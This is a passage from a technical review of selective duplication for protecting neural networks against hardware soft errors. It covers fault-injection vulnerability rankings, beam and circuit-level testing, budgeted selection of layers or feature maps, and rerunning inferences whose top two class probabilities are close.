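| GoogleNet | 5,632 | 1,536 | 3.7× |
| MobileNet | 640 | 128 | 5.0× |
| ResNet50 | 3,584 | 384 | 9.4× |
| ShuffleNet | 1,664 | 1,280 | 1.3× |
| SqueezeNet | 3,072 | 896 | 3.4× |
| VGG19 (within 2.5%) | 2,560 | 1,536 | 1.7× |
| Geometric mean | 2,382 | 738 | 3.2× |

Every injection takes about the same time, so the analysis with ΔLoss was 3.2 times faster on average. The speedup ranged from 9.4 times for ResNet50 to almost none for ShuffleNet. VGG19 levelled off at about 97.5% agreement. Its feature maps contain about 2,700 activations on average, against 241 to 656 in the other networks, and Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that even 12,288 injections per map were too few to make the reference reliable. Comparing curves is also a less strict test than comparing the position of each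 map, but it is adequate for choosing what to duplicate, since swapping two maps of similar vulnerability makes little difference to the total.

### Estimating vulnerability without injection

In *HarDNN*, Mahmoud and colleagues also tried six shortcuts that need only fault-free runs on sample images. Three rank each feature map by the largest value, range or overall magnitude of its activations. One uses gradients, which measure how much a slight change in each activation would change the loss. The other two combine gradients with how close the competing classes are to the top one.

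The six shortcuts were much faster than injection, but not accurate enough. The gradient method was the most accurate of the six, with an average distance of 0.067 from the baseline ranking, compared with 0.004 for ΔLoss and 0.006 for counting changed classes. The comparison favors ΔLoss because the baseline was also a ΔLoss ranking, though made from different images. Counting changed classes didn't have that advantage, but its ranking was still about eleven times closer to the baseline than the gradient ranking was. For ResNet50, the gradients took 2.5 hours to compute, compared with 35.5 hours for injection, and one of the activation measures took about a minute. The two combined methods took 15 to 17 hours, partly because the software processed their images one at a time.

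Activation size is a poor guide to vulnerability because it reflects the values a feature map normally contains, but not how later layers use them. Those layers may multiply large values by weights close to zero, or rely on a map of small values to decide between two similar classes.

Gradients take the later layers into account, but they measure the effect of a tiny change, and a bit flip can cause a large one. Suppose a pooling block contains 20 and 31. Pooling keeps the 31, so the gradient for the 20 is zero, and a slight change to the 20 would have no effect. But a flip that turns the 20 into 84 would change the pooling output to 84. *HarDNN* still recommends gradients for a quick first look, but in their later paper Mahmoud and colleagues dropped all six shortcuts because none came close enough to the injection results.

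*DeepVigor+* (Ahmadilivani, Raik and colleagues, 2024) argues that even statistical fault injection takes too long on large CNNs and offers a partly analytical method instead.

A more recent approach borrows from explainable AI, which tries to work out which parts of a network are responsible for its answer. *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (Soroush, Shirazi and Raji, 2025) uses layer-wise relevance propagation. This method divides the network's output score among the activations that produced it, in proportion to their contributions, then repeats this layer by layer back towards the input. If an activation has a relevance of 10 and its three inputs contributed 60%, 30% and 10% of its value, the inputs receive 6, 3 and 1. Soroush and colleagues score individual weights in the same way, then store three copies of the top 1% and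 use the majority value.

They report that reliability improved by more than 60% for AlexNet at a bit error rate of 1 in 10,000. Accuracy fell by at most 2% when they protected the selected weights, but dropped below 30% when they protected the same number of weights chosen by size. They report 1% extra memory, compared with 200% for storing three copies of every weight. Two extra copies of 1% of the weights would add 2%, so either the memory test protected fewer weights or the figure is too low.

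The test is a bigger problem, because the published algorithm injects faults only into the weights that the method has selected and tripled. If the comparison followed that algorithm, a scheme that protected other weights had little chance of doing well. Real faults could hit any weight. AlexNet has about 60 million weights, so an error rate of 1 in 10,000 means about 6,000 faulty weights, and tripling 1% of the weights would repair only about 60 of them.

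The algorithm also always flips the second-highest exponent bit of a 32-bit number. For nearly any trained weight, that flip divides the value by 2⁶⁴, which effectively deletes the weight. A relevance score measures how much a weight contributed, so it should be good at predicting the effect of deleting that weight. It may be much worse at predicting the effect of a flip that makes an unimportant weight enormous.

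Soroush and colleagues tested two older CNNs on small-image datasets. Their method protects stored weights, which ECC memory can also do, but doesn't detect errors in the arithmetic. Relevance may still be useful for choosing which feature maps to duplicate, but testing this would require comparing it with an injection-based ranking on the same network, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their six shortcuts.

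### Software injection, hardware simulation and particle beams

Injection-based rankings depend on an assumption about how a hardware fault appears in software. Mahmoud and colleagues assume that it corrupts one activation. Researchers have to test closer to the hardware to find out whether that is realistic, and each method of doing so has its own limitations.

| Test | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
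|---|---|---|
| Software injection into activations or weights | Which layers or feature maps pass a given error on to the answer | How often that error occurs, or whether real faults look like it |
| Injection into GPU instructions | Effects of wrong addresses and crashes as well as wrong numbers | Effects of faults in circuits that instructions can't reach |
| Simulation of the circuit | How a fault in a particular register spreads | Results for large networks in a reasonable time |
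| Particle beam | How often a real chip fails under radiation | Where in the chip or the network an error began |

Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, exposed GPUs to neutron beams for the equivalent of more than 380,000 years of normal operation. A beam strikes the whole chip, including the control circuits that software can't reach. When the GPUs multiplied matrices, a single particle usually corrupted several elements of the result, sometimes a whole rectangular block. When the researchers used software to flip one bit in an instruction's output, exactly one element was wrong.

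They then used software to inject faults that affected all 32 threads in a warp, the group of threads that a GPU runs in step. On YOLOv3, a mixture of fault types changed the detections 3.53 times as often as single-bit flips did in 16-bit arithmetic, and 8.66 times as often in 32-bit. The results from the mixture were close to those from the beam, but this agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems because the software tests used only video frames that had already produced serious errors in the beam. Even so, single-bit flips did much less damage on the same frames, so a failure rate based on them alone is likely to be too low.

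The ranking of feature maps may be more reliable than the failure rate. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three kinds of error in AlexNet: a single flipped bit, a random 8-bit value and a random floating-point value within the normal range. The network's total vulnerability rose from 0.0062 with single flips to 0.0155 with random floating-point values, yet each map's share of the total hardly changed. All three errors affect only one activation, so the test doesn't show whether the ranking would hold for the kind of fault seen in the beam, which can corrupt a block of activations at once.

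A beam test shows only the final output, so it can't answer that question directly. Researchers can follow a fault from its source by simulating the chip at register-transfer level (RTL), which describes the circuit as registers and the logic between them. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) cites a survey in which Rech notes that RTL simulation gives full visibility and that software injection misses some failures in the flow of execution.

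Circuit simulation is slow. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues estimate that simulating their matrix-multiplication tests for one configuration would take 480,000 hours, or about 55 years. Chai and colleagues note that the detailed designs of the latest GPUs are usually secret, so simulators have to model older ones. Circuit simulation is more practical for small accelerators whose designs are available, like the one Jonckers and colleagues studied.

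The choice of test can change which part looks vulnerable, and therefore which part an engineer makes a priority. In their 2018 paper, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also examined an older pedestrian detector that doesn't use a neural network. When they replaced program variables with random values in the step that resizes the image, 20% of the injections caused silent corruption, and all of these seriously affected the detections. When they flipped bits in registers or instruction results during the same step, none of the errors affected the detections.

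Researchers can combine slow, detailed tests with fast ones. *Fast and Accurate Error Simulation for CNNs against Soft Errors* (Bolchini, Cassano and colleagues, 2022) takes error patterns from lower-level fault injection and reproduces them in a much faster simulation of the network. This is a sensible compromise for selective duplication, because the slow tests supply realistic errors and the fast ones can repeat them often enough to rank the parts by vulnerability.

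### Deciding which changes count

All of these measurements also depend on what counts as a changed answer. The strictest definition is any difference from the fault-free output. Chai and colleagues use this definition for language models, counting a single different token (a word or piece of a word) as silent corruption even if the meaning stays the same. Their overall vulnerability factor also includes crashes, which makes sense for judging a system's reliability. But a crash is visible without a second copy, so crashes shouldn't influence the choice of what to duplicate.

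Mahmoud and colleagues count an error only if it turns a correct classification into a wrong one, and they ignore images that the network misclassifies without a fault. This is a natural choice for a classifier that reports only its top class. If another program also uses the probabilities, a drop in the top class's probability from 83% to 58% could matter even though the label is the same.

Object detection needs a more detailed rule because the boxes around objects can shift slightly without harm. In their 2018 paper, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues treat a pedestrian as detected if the box from the faulty run overlaps the fault-free one by at least half. They then measure recall, the share of fault-free detections that also appear in the faulty run, and precision, the share of the faulty run's detections that are genuine. An error has no impact if both stay at 100%. It has a minor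 impact if recall stays at 100% and precision is at least 90%, and a major impact otherwise. The rule is stricter about missed pedestrians than false detections because a miss may lead to a death, while a false detection may make a car stop unnecessarily.

The definition of an error can change how effective a protection method appears. In the neutron-beam tests, ECC reduced the total number of silent corruptions but not the number that affected detections. With YOLOv1, these serious errors made up 8% of silent corruptions without ECC and 61% with it. Counting every changed output would therefore have overstated ECC's usefulness.

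For selective duplication, it makes sense to count only the errors that would change what the application does, since otherwise engineers may spend computation on protecting parts whose errors are harmless. The resulting ranking is specific to one application, so engineers would need to repeat the analysis if the network's output were used differently. This approach also requires more injections. If only one in ten changed outputs matters, an engineer needs roughly ten times as many injections to estimate the rate with the same relative precision.

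## Which parts should be duplicated, and how many errors does that catch?

Once engineers know how vulnerable each part of a network is and what it would cost to duplicate, they have to decide how to spend a limited budget. Suppose part *i* accounts for a share vᵢ of the network's vulnerability, and duplicating it adds kᵢ to the cost, in MACs or milliseconds. With a budget *B*, the task is to choose the set of parts that gives the largest

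coverage = Σ vᵢ, while keeping Σ kᵢ ≤ B,

where both sums run over the chosen parts. Error coverage is the share of answer-changing errors that a protection scheme catches under a stated fault model. The formula assumes that the comparison catches every error in a duplicated part.

Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem, after the task of filling a bag with the most valuable items without exceeding a weight limit. Engineers can also set the coverage they need and look for the set of parts that provides it with the least overhead. *FastFlip* (2024) uses this approach to choose which instructions to protect in ordinary programs. It finds the exact answer by dynamic programming, which uses the best selections from shorter lists to find the best selection from a longer one. Repeating the calculation for a range of targets gives the lowest overhead at each level of coverage.

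Adding up the vulnerabilities works only if the parts don't overlap. Feature maps don't overlap with each other, but a layer overlaps with each of its own feature maps, so adding its vulnerability to theirs would count some errors twice. *Silent Blindness* (2026) addresses a more general version of this problem in hardware malware detectors, which use decision trees instead of neural networks. Each protected unit covers a set of places where a fault could occur, so the benefit of adding a unit depends on what the others already cover. The study also considers an attacker who picks the single most damaging fault, so the aim there is to limit the worst remaining damage, not the total. For the detector it recommends, a budget of 35% of the detector's area cut the worst loss of recall (the share of malware detected) from 60.1 percentage points to 3.3, and larger budgets achieved very little more.

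### Ranking by vulnerability or by value for money

The simplest way to choose is to sort the parts by vulnerability and duplicate them in that order until the coverage is high enough. Mahmoud and colleagues do this with feature maps. The method is quick, but it doesn't account for how much computation each duplicate adds. In the earlier example, it ranks map A, with 2% of the network's MACs, ahead of map B, with 0.1%. But an engineer could duplicate twenty maps like B for the same number of MACs, and together they would cover eight times as much vulnerability as A.

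Dividing each part's vulnerability by its cost avoids this problem. For feature maps, the result is surprisingly simple. A map's share of the MACs appears in both its vulnerability and its cost, so it cancels:

vulnerability / cost = (MAC share × propagation) / MAC share = propagation.

The maps that give the most coverage per extra MAC are therefore those where an error is most likely to change the answer, whatever their size. Mahmoud and colleagues sort by vulnerability instead, so choosing maps this way from their data should give coverage at least as good as they report for the same number of extra MACs, and possibly better. This ranking depends on their assumption that faults arise in proportion to MACs. On hardware where they don't, engineers would have to estimate separately how often faults arise in each map and how likely an error there is to change the answer.

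Ranking parts by value can still lose coverage when the next part on the list is too big for the remaining budget. The loss can't exceed what that part would have contributed, so it hardly matters with ResNet50's 26,560 feature maps but can be large with five layers. *Silent Blindness* therefore compares the ranked selection with the single best part that fits the budget and keeps the better one. If the parts don't overlap, this guarantees at least half of the best possible coverage.

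### Searching for a range of trade-offs

A designer may not know the time budget in advance and may prefer to see how much robustness each extra millisecond adds. In their 2022 study of layer duplication, Bolchini and colleagues search for a set of good trade-offs between running time and robustness, which they define as the probability that the network's output is still usable after a fault.

For layer *i*, let sᵢ be the probability that a fault makes the layer's output wrong, and uᵢ the share of those wrong outputs that still lead to a usable final answer. The layer's robustness is

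Rᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + sᵢuᵢ.

The first term covers faults that leave the layer's output unchanged, and the second covers errors that do no harm later. To get the robustness of the whole network, Bolchini and colleagues weight each layer by its share of the running time, because a longer-running layer is more likely to be running when a fault strikes:

R = Σ Rᵢtᵢ / T,

where tᵢ is the layer's running time and *T* is the network's. Duplicating a layer sets its Rᵢ to 1, because they assume that the system catches any error there and repeats the layer. The new running time is

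T + Σ (tᵢ + cᵢ),

where the sum covers only the duplicated layers and cᵢ is the time for each check. The formula leaves out the time spent repeating layers, since faults are rare.

The search represents each selection as a string of ones and zeros, with a one for every layer to be duplicated. A genetic algorithm called NSGA-II combines pairs of strings and occasionally flips a digit. It favours selections that no other candidate beats on both robustness and time. The best of these form a Pareto front, a set in which improving one measure worsens the other.

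The genetic search took almost a minute for the four networks in the study. Sorting the layers by vulnerability factor took about a second and gave selections on or very close to the Pareto front. In the formulas, a layer's chance of being hit by a fault and the time added by duplicating it, apart from the check, are both proportional to its running time. The running times cancel much as they do for feature maps, so sorting by vulnerability factor is nearly the same as sorting by protection gained per unit of added time, which is why it does so well. The genetic search mainly offers more selections to choose from.

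It may also be more complex than the problem requires. PilotNet, one of the four networks, has ten layers, so it has only 1,024 possible selections, and a computer can try them all. Bolchini and colleagues planned to study a version of YOLO with about 280 layers, which would have roughly 10⁸⁴ possible selections, too many to try. The exact method in *FastFlip* should still work at that size, because robustness and time are both simple sums over layers.

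Genetic search is more useful when a design has several goals or awkward constraints. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) uses NSGA-II to divide a network's layers among different accelerators, balancing delay, energy use and the accuracy lost to faults. It also limits how many runs of consecutive layers the network can be split into, and repairs any candidate that exceeds the limit. The method doesn't duplicate layers, but a designer could add duplication as an option for each layer.

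### A steering network, layer by layer

Comma is the steering network whose layer and check times appeared earlier. Bolchini and colleagues count its output as usable if it is within 5 degrees of the expected angle. They publish enough data on the timing and robustness of its five layers to work through the selection by hand. In the table below, the first four columns come from their paper, and the last three are calculated from the formulas.

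| Layer | Time (ms) | Check (ms) | Robustness | Gain if duplicated (points) | Extra time | Points gained per 1% extra time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Convolution 1 | 76.253 | 0.394 | 0.81 | 5.96 | 31.5% | 0.19 |
| Convolution 2 | 81.231 | 0.318 | 0.74 | 8.69 | 33.6% | 0.26 |
| Convolution 3 | 85.208 | 0.322 | 0.73 | 9.47 | 35.2% | 0.27 |
| Bias addition 1 | 0.158 | 0.389 | 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.2% | 0.01 |
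| Bias addition 2 | 0.151 | about 0 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.1% | 0.92 |

With no protection, the network's robustness is 0.758, which is the average across its layers weighted by each layer's share of the 243.0-millisecond running time. Duplicating the third convolution and the last layer raises robustness to 0.853 and adds 35% to the running time.

Only 8% of faults in the last layer leave a usable answer, but few faults should occur there because the layer runs for just 0.06% of the total time. Duplicating it adds only 0.06 percentage points of robustness. That is still the most robustness for its overhead in the table, because duplicating the layer adds almost no overhead, but the gain is too small to make up for leaving a convolution unprotected.

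Protecting the first bias addition gives the smallest gain in robustness for the time it takes. It adds 0.547 milliseconds and raises robustness by 0.003 percentage points, and the check takes longer than the layer itself. An engineer could leave this layer unprotected in almost any design.

Ranking parts by value can fail when the parts are large. With a budget of 34% extra time, an engineer working down the list would duplicate the last layer and then find that the third convolution doesn't fit. Stopping there would leave robustness at 0.759, but skipping to the second convolution would raise it to 0.846.

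Selection doesn't always save much time. In the example, duplicating the third convolution and the last layer removes 39% of the network's vulnerability for 35% more running time, barely better than choosing work to duplicate at random. The three convolutions take up nearly all the running time and are about equally fragile, so no selection of layers can do much better. Selective duplication is worthwhile when vulnerability per unit of running time varies widely between parts.

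These figures are illustrative and don't reproduce the published result. Bolchini and colleagues report a robustness of 84% for the unprotected network, but the values in their table don't give that figure. They write that the network fails in 92% of cases when the last layer produces a wrong output, so the robustness column may contain uᵢ instead of Rᵢ. If so, the unprotected network's robustness would be 89.6%, and duplicating the same two layers would raise it to 93.7%. The unprotected figure still wouldn't match the reported 84%, but the layers would rank in the same order of value.

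Robustness can also make a selection seem more effective than it is, because it counts faults that would be harmless even without protection. For PilotNet and a small image classifier, Bolchini and colleagues found that giving up about 1% of robustness cut the running time by about 150 milliseconds compared with duplicating every layer. PilotNet already had a robustness of 96% without protection, so raising it to 99% means catching about three-quarters of its harmful faults. Vgg11, a traffic-sign classifier, started at 64%, so reaching 99% would mean catching about 97% of its harmful faults.

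### Feature maps in seven image networks

Feature maps offer more room for selection than layers because they are more numerous and vary widely in vulnerability. Mahmoud and colleagues published the main measurements in 2021, using seven networks that classify images from ImageNet, a large public collection. On average, covering 90% of the errors that changed a correct classification took 62% more MACs, though SqueezeNet needed only 29% more. Engineers who picked maps without regard to vulnerability would expect to need about 90% more MACs for the same coverage.

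Even 90% coverage leaves one dangerous error in ten undetected. In *HarDNN*, Mahmoud and colleagues describe the SqueezeNet result as a tenfold improvement in resilience for about 30% more computation. The tenfold improvement is equivalent to 90% coverage, because with only a tenth of the dangerous errors undetected, the network is a tenth as likely to give a wrong answer because of a fault.

In every network, the percentage of extra MACs was lower than the percentage of errors covered, but covering the last few errors could take many more MACs. MobileNet reached nearly 98% coverage with 64% more MACs. Covering the final 2% would require duplicating the remaining 36% of MACs. An error in that final group is therefore roughly 25 times less likely to change the answer than an error in the rest of the network. *HarDNN* attributes the steep rise in extra MACs in networks like MobileNet and SqueezeNet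 to large feature maps whose errors seldom change the answer. Unless the application requires almost complete coverage, it makes sense to leave those maps unprotected.

The shape of the curve also depends on the order in which maps are added. A large map with low propagation can still rank fairly high by total vulnerability because its size gives it more opportunities for a fault. Ranking by propagation would leave such maps until later, so moderate coverage would require fewer extra MACs, but covering every map would still double the number of MACs.

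In ResNet50, the vulnerable maps were spread across many layers, although the earlier layers were more vulnerable overall. This is a reason not to duplicate whole layers, but layer duplication may still be easier to build, particularly if a library doesn't let engineers change the number of filters.

Mahmoud and colleagues randomly held out 10,000 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images when choosing which parts to duplicate, and coverage on those images closely matched their predictions. A selection made on one sample of images should therefore work on another from the same source.

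The validation used the same kind of fault as the analysis, a single flipped bit in one activation. It also used images from the same dataset, so it didn't test the effect of a different camera or bad weather. Predicting which maps contain the dangerous errors differs from testing the finished system, where the duplication or comparison could also fail. *ESupNNet* (2026) notes that selective redundancy needs two injection campaigns, one to find the critical layers and another to validate the protected network.

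### Layers of an object detector

An older result suggests a similar trade-off for object detection. In their 2018 study of YOLO, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues scored each layer by

duplication impact = instructions / (running time × vulnerability factor).

The number of instructions represents the extra computation needed to duplicate the layer, and the running time again represents the chance of a fault there. A higher score means more computation for the same benefit, so the layers with the highest scores are the first to leave out of duplication.

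The researchers measured overhead in instructions rather than time because duplicating a small layer on a mostly idle GPU may hardly lengthen the run. The extra instructions still use energy, and a smaller GPU might not have spare capacity to run them. They used a Tesla K20, a GPU from 2012, so the tradeoff could be quite different on current hardware.

The researchers started from full duplication and dropped the worst-value layers. Detecting 90% of the errors required an overhead of 57%, while detecting 80% required 45%. These figures apply to faults that corrupt an instruction's result. For flipped bits in registers, 84% detection came with an overhead of about 47%. The researchers calculated the trade-off from measurements of each layer and didn't report a separate fault-injection test on the protected version of YOLO.

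YOLO's convolutional layers take 91% of its running time, which limits how much time selective duplication can save. Leaving the two fully connected layers unduplicated saves very little, because they take only 2% of the time. They are the obvious layers to leave out, since faults injected into them caused no silent corruption.

Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested a protected version of the older pedestrian detector in the same study. Its stages differ much more than YOLO's layers, which makes it easier to choose which to protect. One stage takes almost half the running time and rarely caused a serious error, so they left it unprotected. They duplicated two others that take 14% and 22% of the time, and protected a few colour settings in another.

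Duplicating the arithmetic in those stages added 11.8% to the running time when ECC already protected the memory. Without ECC, the stored values also needed duplicating and checking, which raised the overhead to 84.8%. Both versions caught more than 80% of the errors that had a major impact on detection. An overhead figure for selective duplication is therefore hard to interpret without information about the hardware's existing protection.

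### Kernels in a medical classifier

In *A Selective Mitigation Technique of Soft Errors for DNN Models*, Adam, Mohamed and Ibrahim (2021) trained DenseNet201, a deep image classifier, to recognise surgical instruments and injected faults while it ran on a GTX 980 GPU. They then protected its most vulnerable kernels by running each three times and taking the majority result. This reduced the share of injections that caused a misclassification from 6.463% to 0.21% and increased the running time by only 0.3035%. Duplicating every kernel would have increased it by 100.3%.

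Adam and colleagues identified four especially vulnerable kernels but say they left one unprotected. That kernel copies data for most of the network's layers, so running it three times would have added too much time.

In a large network, the 0.3% of extra time gives almost complete protection to only a small part of the computation. Running a kernel three times adds twice its original running time, so the protected kernels, which rearrange data, add constants and normalise values, must take only about 0.15% of the total. The ten inference kernels described in the paper don't include one for matrix multiplication, which accounts for most of the arithmetic in a convolution. If faults occur in proportion to running time, as Bolchini and colleagues assume, only about one fault in 650 would hit the protected kernels.

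The large reduction in errors therefore probably reflects where the faults were injected. If few of them hit the matrix multiplications, the test provides little evidence about faults there. But it does show that faults in some small kernels can do a lot of damage, and that protecting those kernels adds little overhead. A design that duplicates the convolutions should probably protect them too.

### Why the percentages can't be ranked

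The table shows why these results can't be ranked to find the scheme with the highest coverage for the lowest overhead.

| Study | What it protects | Faults tested | What counts as an error | Errors caught | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues, 2021 | Feature maps in seven networks | One flipped bit in an activation | A correct class becomes wrong | 90% | 62% more MACs |
| Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, 2018 | Layers of YOLO | Wrong instruction results | Detections change | 90% | 57% overhead |
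| Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues, 2018 | Layers of YOLO | Flipped bits in registers | Detections change | 84% | 47% overhead |
| Adam and colleagues, 2021 | Kernels in DenseNet201, run three times | Average of three injection modes | The class changes | 97% | 0.3% more time |
| *Emulated Integrity Replica*, 2026 | MACs in LeNet-5's dense layers | Errors of several bits | The class changes | All observed | 5% of MACs rechecked |
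| Tedeschi and colleagues, 2026 | All of an accelerator's calculations | Faults in the simulated circuit | A wrong result reaches memory | About 97% | 70–90% more time |

Each percentage is a share of a different set of errors. A scheme that protects arithmetic should do well in a test that corrupts only arithmetic, but it may do much worse when the test also corrupts memory addresses or control circuits. Comparing percentages from different tests therefore doesn't show which scheme is better.

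In the DenseNet201 study, the misclassification rate depended heavily on the type of fault injected, even on a single network and GPU. Before protection, misclassifications followed 0.70% of injections into registers, 2.20% of those into the addresses that instructions write to, and 16.49% of those into the values that instructions produce. The headline figure of 6.463% is the plain average of these three rates, which is appropriate only if real faults are divided equally among the three types. The paper gives no reason to expect this. If more faults were in registers and fewer in the values produced, the average for the same unprotected network would be much lower.

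Results for full duplication also differ. Bolchini and colleagues assume that duplicating a whole network in software catches every error, while Tedeschi and colleagues measured a fall of about 97% in wrong results when duplicating it in hardware. Because the first figure is an assumption and the second is a measurement, the three-point difference doesn't show that software duplication is better.

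The result from *Emulated Integrity Replica* looks better than any of the feature-map results, but it concerns faults in the dense layers, which contain only about a fifth of LeNet-5's MACs, so it doesn't show that rechecking 5% of ResNet50 would protect its convolutions.

Most measurements of duplicating a fixed part of a network date from 2018 to 2022 and were made on even older networks. Recent work has focused more on hardware that makes selective protection easier to apply. For example, *FORTALESA* (Cherezova, Jutman and Jenihhin, 2025) describes a grid of multipliers that can switch between three execution modes while the accelerator is running. Such designs could reduce the overhead of protecting selected layers, but engineers would still need to measure which layers to protect in their own network.

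A fair comparison would test the schemes on the same network and hardware, with the same mix of faults and the same definition of an error. It should also report how many errors remain, because a high percentage caught can hide a high starting rate. The rate of undetected wrong answers is

fault rate × probability that a fault changes the answer × (1 − coverage).

The middle term varies widely between networks. On the relative scale that Mahmoud and colleagues use, AlexNet's vulnerability is 0.00621 and ResNet50's is 0.0000379, so AlexNet is about 164 times as vulnerable. Covering 90% of AlexNet's errors would still leave it about 16 times as vulnerable as an unprotected ResNet50. These numbers are based on changes in loss, so they aren't probabilities. A designer would need a further experiment to convert them.

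The same scale can show how much duplication a network needs to meet a target. Mahmoud and colleagues use 0.00007 as an example, which ResNet50, MobileNet and ShuffleNet meet without protection. SqueezeNet, at 0.0000954, would need about 27% coverage, and GoogleNet, at 0.000154, would need about 55%. AlexNet would need almost 99%, so replacing it with a more resilient network would probably be easier than duplicating nearly all of it.

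## Can the system decide at run time which inferences to repeat?

When engineers choose before deployment which feature maps to duplicate, the network does the same extra work for every input. But a fault that does no harm on a clear photograph can change the answer on a blurred one. A system that can identify risky inputs as they arrive can repeat inference only for those.

### Why a fault harms one image and not another

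For any two classes, the difference between their final scores, before softmax, is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

score difference = ln(p₁ / p₂).

The network gave the earlier photograph 83% for car and 11% for truck, so car's score was ahead by ln(83/11), or about 2.02. Suppose a second photograph gets 48% for car and 45% for truck, which puts car's score ahead by only about 0.06. A fault that raises truck's score by 1 would leave the first photograph's label unchanged but change the second's to "truck".

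The same flipped bit won't shift the scores equally on every image, because pooling or ReLU may mask it on one and not on another. Errors are much more likely to change the class when the top class has only a small lead over the second. Across the seven image networks that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, injected errors changed the class less than 1% of the time on average, but 11.9% of the time when the top two probabilities were within 0.01 of each other. For ResNet50, that rate was as high as 18%.

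How much accuracy an object detector loses to faults also depends on the image. In *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) injected faults into AlexNet and a YOLO detector and measured the loss of accuracy for each input. Accuracy barely fell for some inputs and fell a lot for others, though the losses varied less for YOLO than for AlexNet.

### Repeating only the close calls

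Mahmoud and colleagues base their rule on the gap between the two highest class probabilities:

gap = p₁ − p₂.

The system runs the network once and calculates the gap. If the gap is at or above a chosen threshold, the system accepts the answer. Otherwise, it runs the whole network again on the same input and compares the two outputs. With a threshold of 0.2, the first photograph (a gap of 0.72) needs one run and the dusk photograph (0.03) needs two. The check takes one subtraction and one comparison and requires no change to the network.

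To test whether the gap indicates vulnerability, the researchers ran AlexNet on 1,000 random images and compared each image's gap in a fault-free run with the number of injected errors that changed its predicted class. The Spearman correlation, which compares how the two measures rank the images, was −0.93. A value of −1 would mean that images with larger gaps always had fewer changes in predicted class. Using the top probability alone instead of the gap gave a correlation of −0.87.

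The top probability is a weaker guide because it doesn't show how close the second-highest probability is. If an image gets 50% for car, that prediction is fairly safe when the other 50% is spread thinly over hundreds of classes, but not when truck gets 49%.

Engineers choose the threshold by fault injection. Mahmoud and colleagues injected 1,000 errors for each correctly classified image in a set of 40,000, or 184 million across the seven networks. They then tried thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and recorded how many harmful errors each covered and how many inferences it repeated. Covering 90% of the harmful errors took 17% more computation on average, and only 9% more for ResNet50. With a rule based on the top probability, the same coverage took 31% more on average and 18% more for ResNet50. The trade-off was similar on the 10,000 held-back images.

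Duplicating fixed feature maps took 62% more computation for the same coverage. Reruns are more efficient because a second inference checks every layer, and the system runs it only on the inputs where an error is most likely to matter.

### What the reruns add

If a share *q* of inputs falls below the threshold, and a rerun takes *r* times the computation of the first run, then

expected overhead = q × r.

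When the rerun uses the same network, *r* is 1 and the overhead is the share of inputs below the threshold. ResNet50's 9% overhead means that the system repeats about nine images in every hundred. Using a smaller network for the rerun would reduce *r* but could cause many false alarms, because two different networks are most likely to disagree on close calls, and the system repeats only those images.

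Faults are rare, so nearly every rerun confirms the first answer. *Towards Scalable and Specialized Application Error Analysis* (Mahmoud, 2020) traces much of the overhead to images that the network misclassifies even without a fault. These images often have a small gap, so the system repeats them and gets the same wrong answer. Repeating them doesn't raise the coverage figures, which include only images that the network normally gets right. This helps explain why reruns suit ResNet50 (75.8% accuracy in 8-bit arithmetic) better than AlexNet (56.0%).

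The share below the threshold can also change after deployment. Suppose a car's camera normally produces a small gap in 9% of frames, but in 90% of frames in thick fog. If fog makes up 5% of the driving, the average overhead is

0.95 × 9% + 0.05 × 90% ≈ 13%.

While the fog lasts, however, the computer has to do 90% more work. If it has capacity for only 20% more, it must drop frames or skip most of the reruns. Skipping them leaves most inferences unchecked when a fault is most likely to change the answer.

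Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that a run of unfamiliar images could raise the overhead to 100%. They suggest detecting such images and temporarily switching to duplicating feature maps, which adds a fixed amount of work. They didn't test this or measure how often such a run would occur on the road. Unfamiliar images also don't always produce a small gap, because a network can give a high probability to the wrong class for an object that wasn't in its training data.

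### When a fault produces a confident wrong answer

The −0.93 correlation is based on the gap from a fault-free run. At run time, the system has only the output it has just computed, which a fault may already have changed. When a fault swapped the probabilities of car and truck in the earlier example, the gap was still 0.72, so a threshold of 0.2 would not trigger a rerun.

A simplified case with two classes shows which errors get through. Let *d* be the correct class's lead in score without a fault, and *s* the amount by which a fault shifts the scores towards the other class. The answer is wrong if *s* is greater than *d*. With a threshold of 0.5, the system repeats the inference if the wrong class leads by less than about 1.1, the score difference between 75% and 25%. The rule therefore catches a wrong answer only if

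d < s < d + 1.1.

A large enough error can produce a confident wrong answer even when the correct class had only a narrow lead. If that lead was 0.3, a shift of 0.8 toward the wrong class produces a narrow wrong answer, which triggers a rerun. A shift of 3 gives the wrong class a probability of about 94%, so the system accepts it.

This makes the 90% coverage figure harder to interpret. The 2021 paper doesn't specify whether it calculates coverage using the gap from the faulty run or the fault-free one. If it uses the fault-free gap, it counts some confident wrong answers as covered when a real system would miss them.

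The injected errors were also fairly small, each a single flipped bit in an 8-bit activation. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in the logic gates of a production-class GPU and found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. Larger errors should produce more confident wrong answers. Mahmoud and colleagues tried larger errors when ranking feature maps, but didn't use them in the rerun experiment.

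Turco, Bellarmino and colleagues (2025), in *DOC*, measured the score gap on faulty outputs, though for lasting faults in stored weights. Their network, ResNet-20, used 32-bit floating point, in which one flipped bit can make a weight enormous. A check on the sum of each layer's activations caught about 98.5% of the wrong predictions. For the subtler faults that remained, the researchers applied a gap test to the final scores, which flagged only about 67% of the images on which a fault could change the prediction.

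The test flagged 5.5% of inferences with a fault present and 5.525% without one, so a small gap is almost no evidence that a fault has occurred. It mostly identifies images on which a fault would be dangerous.

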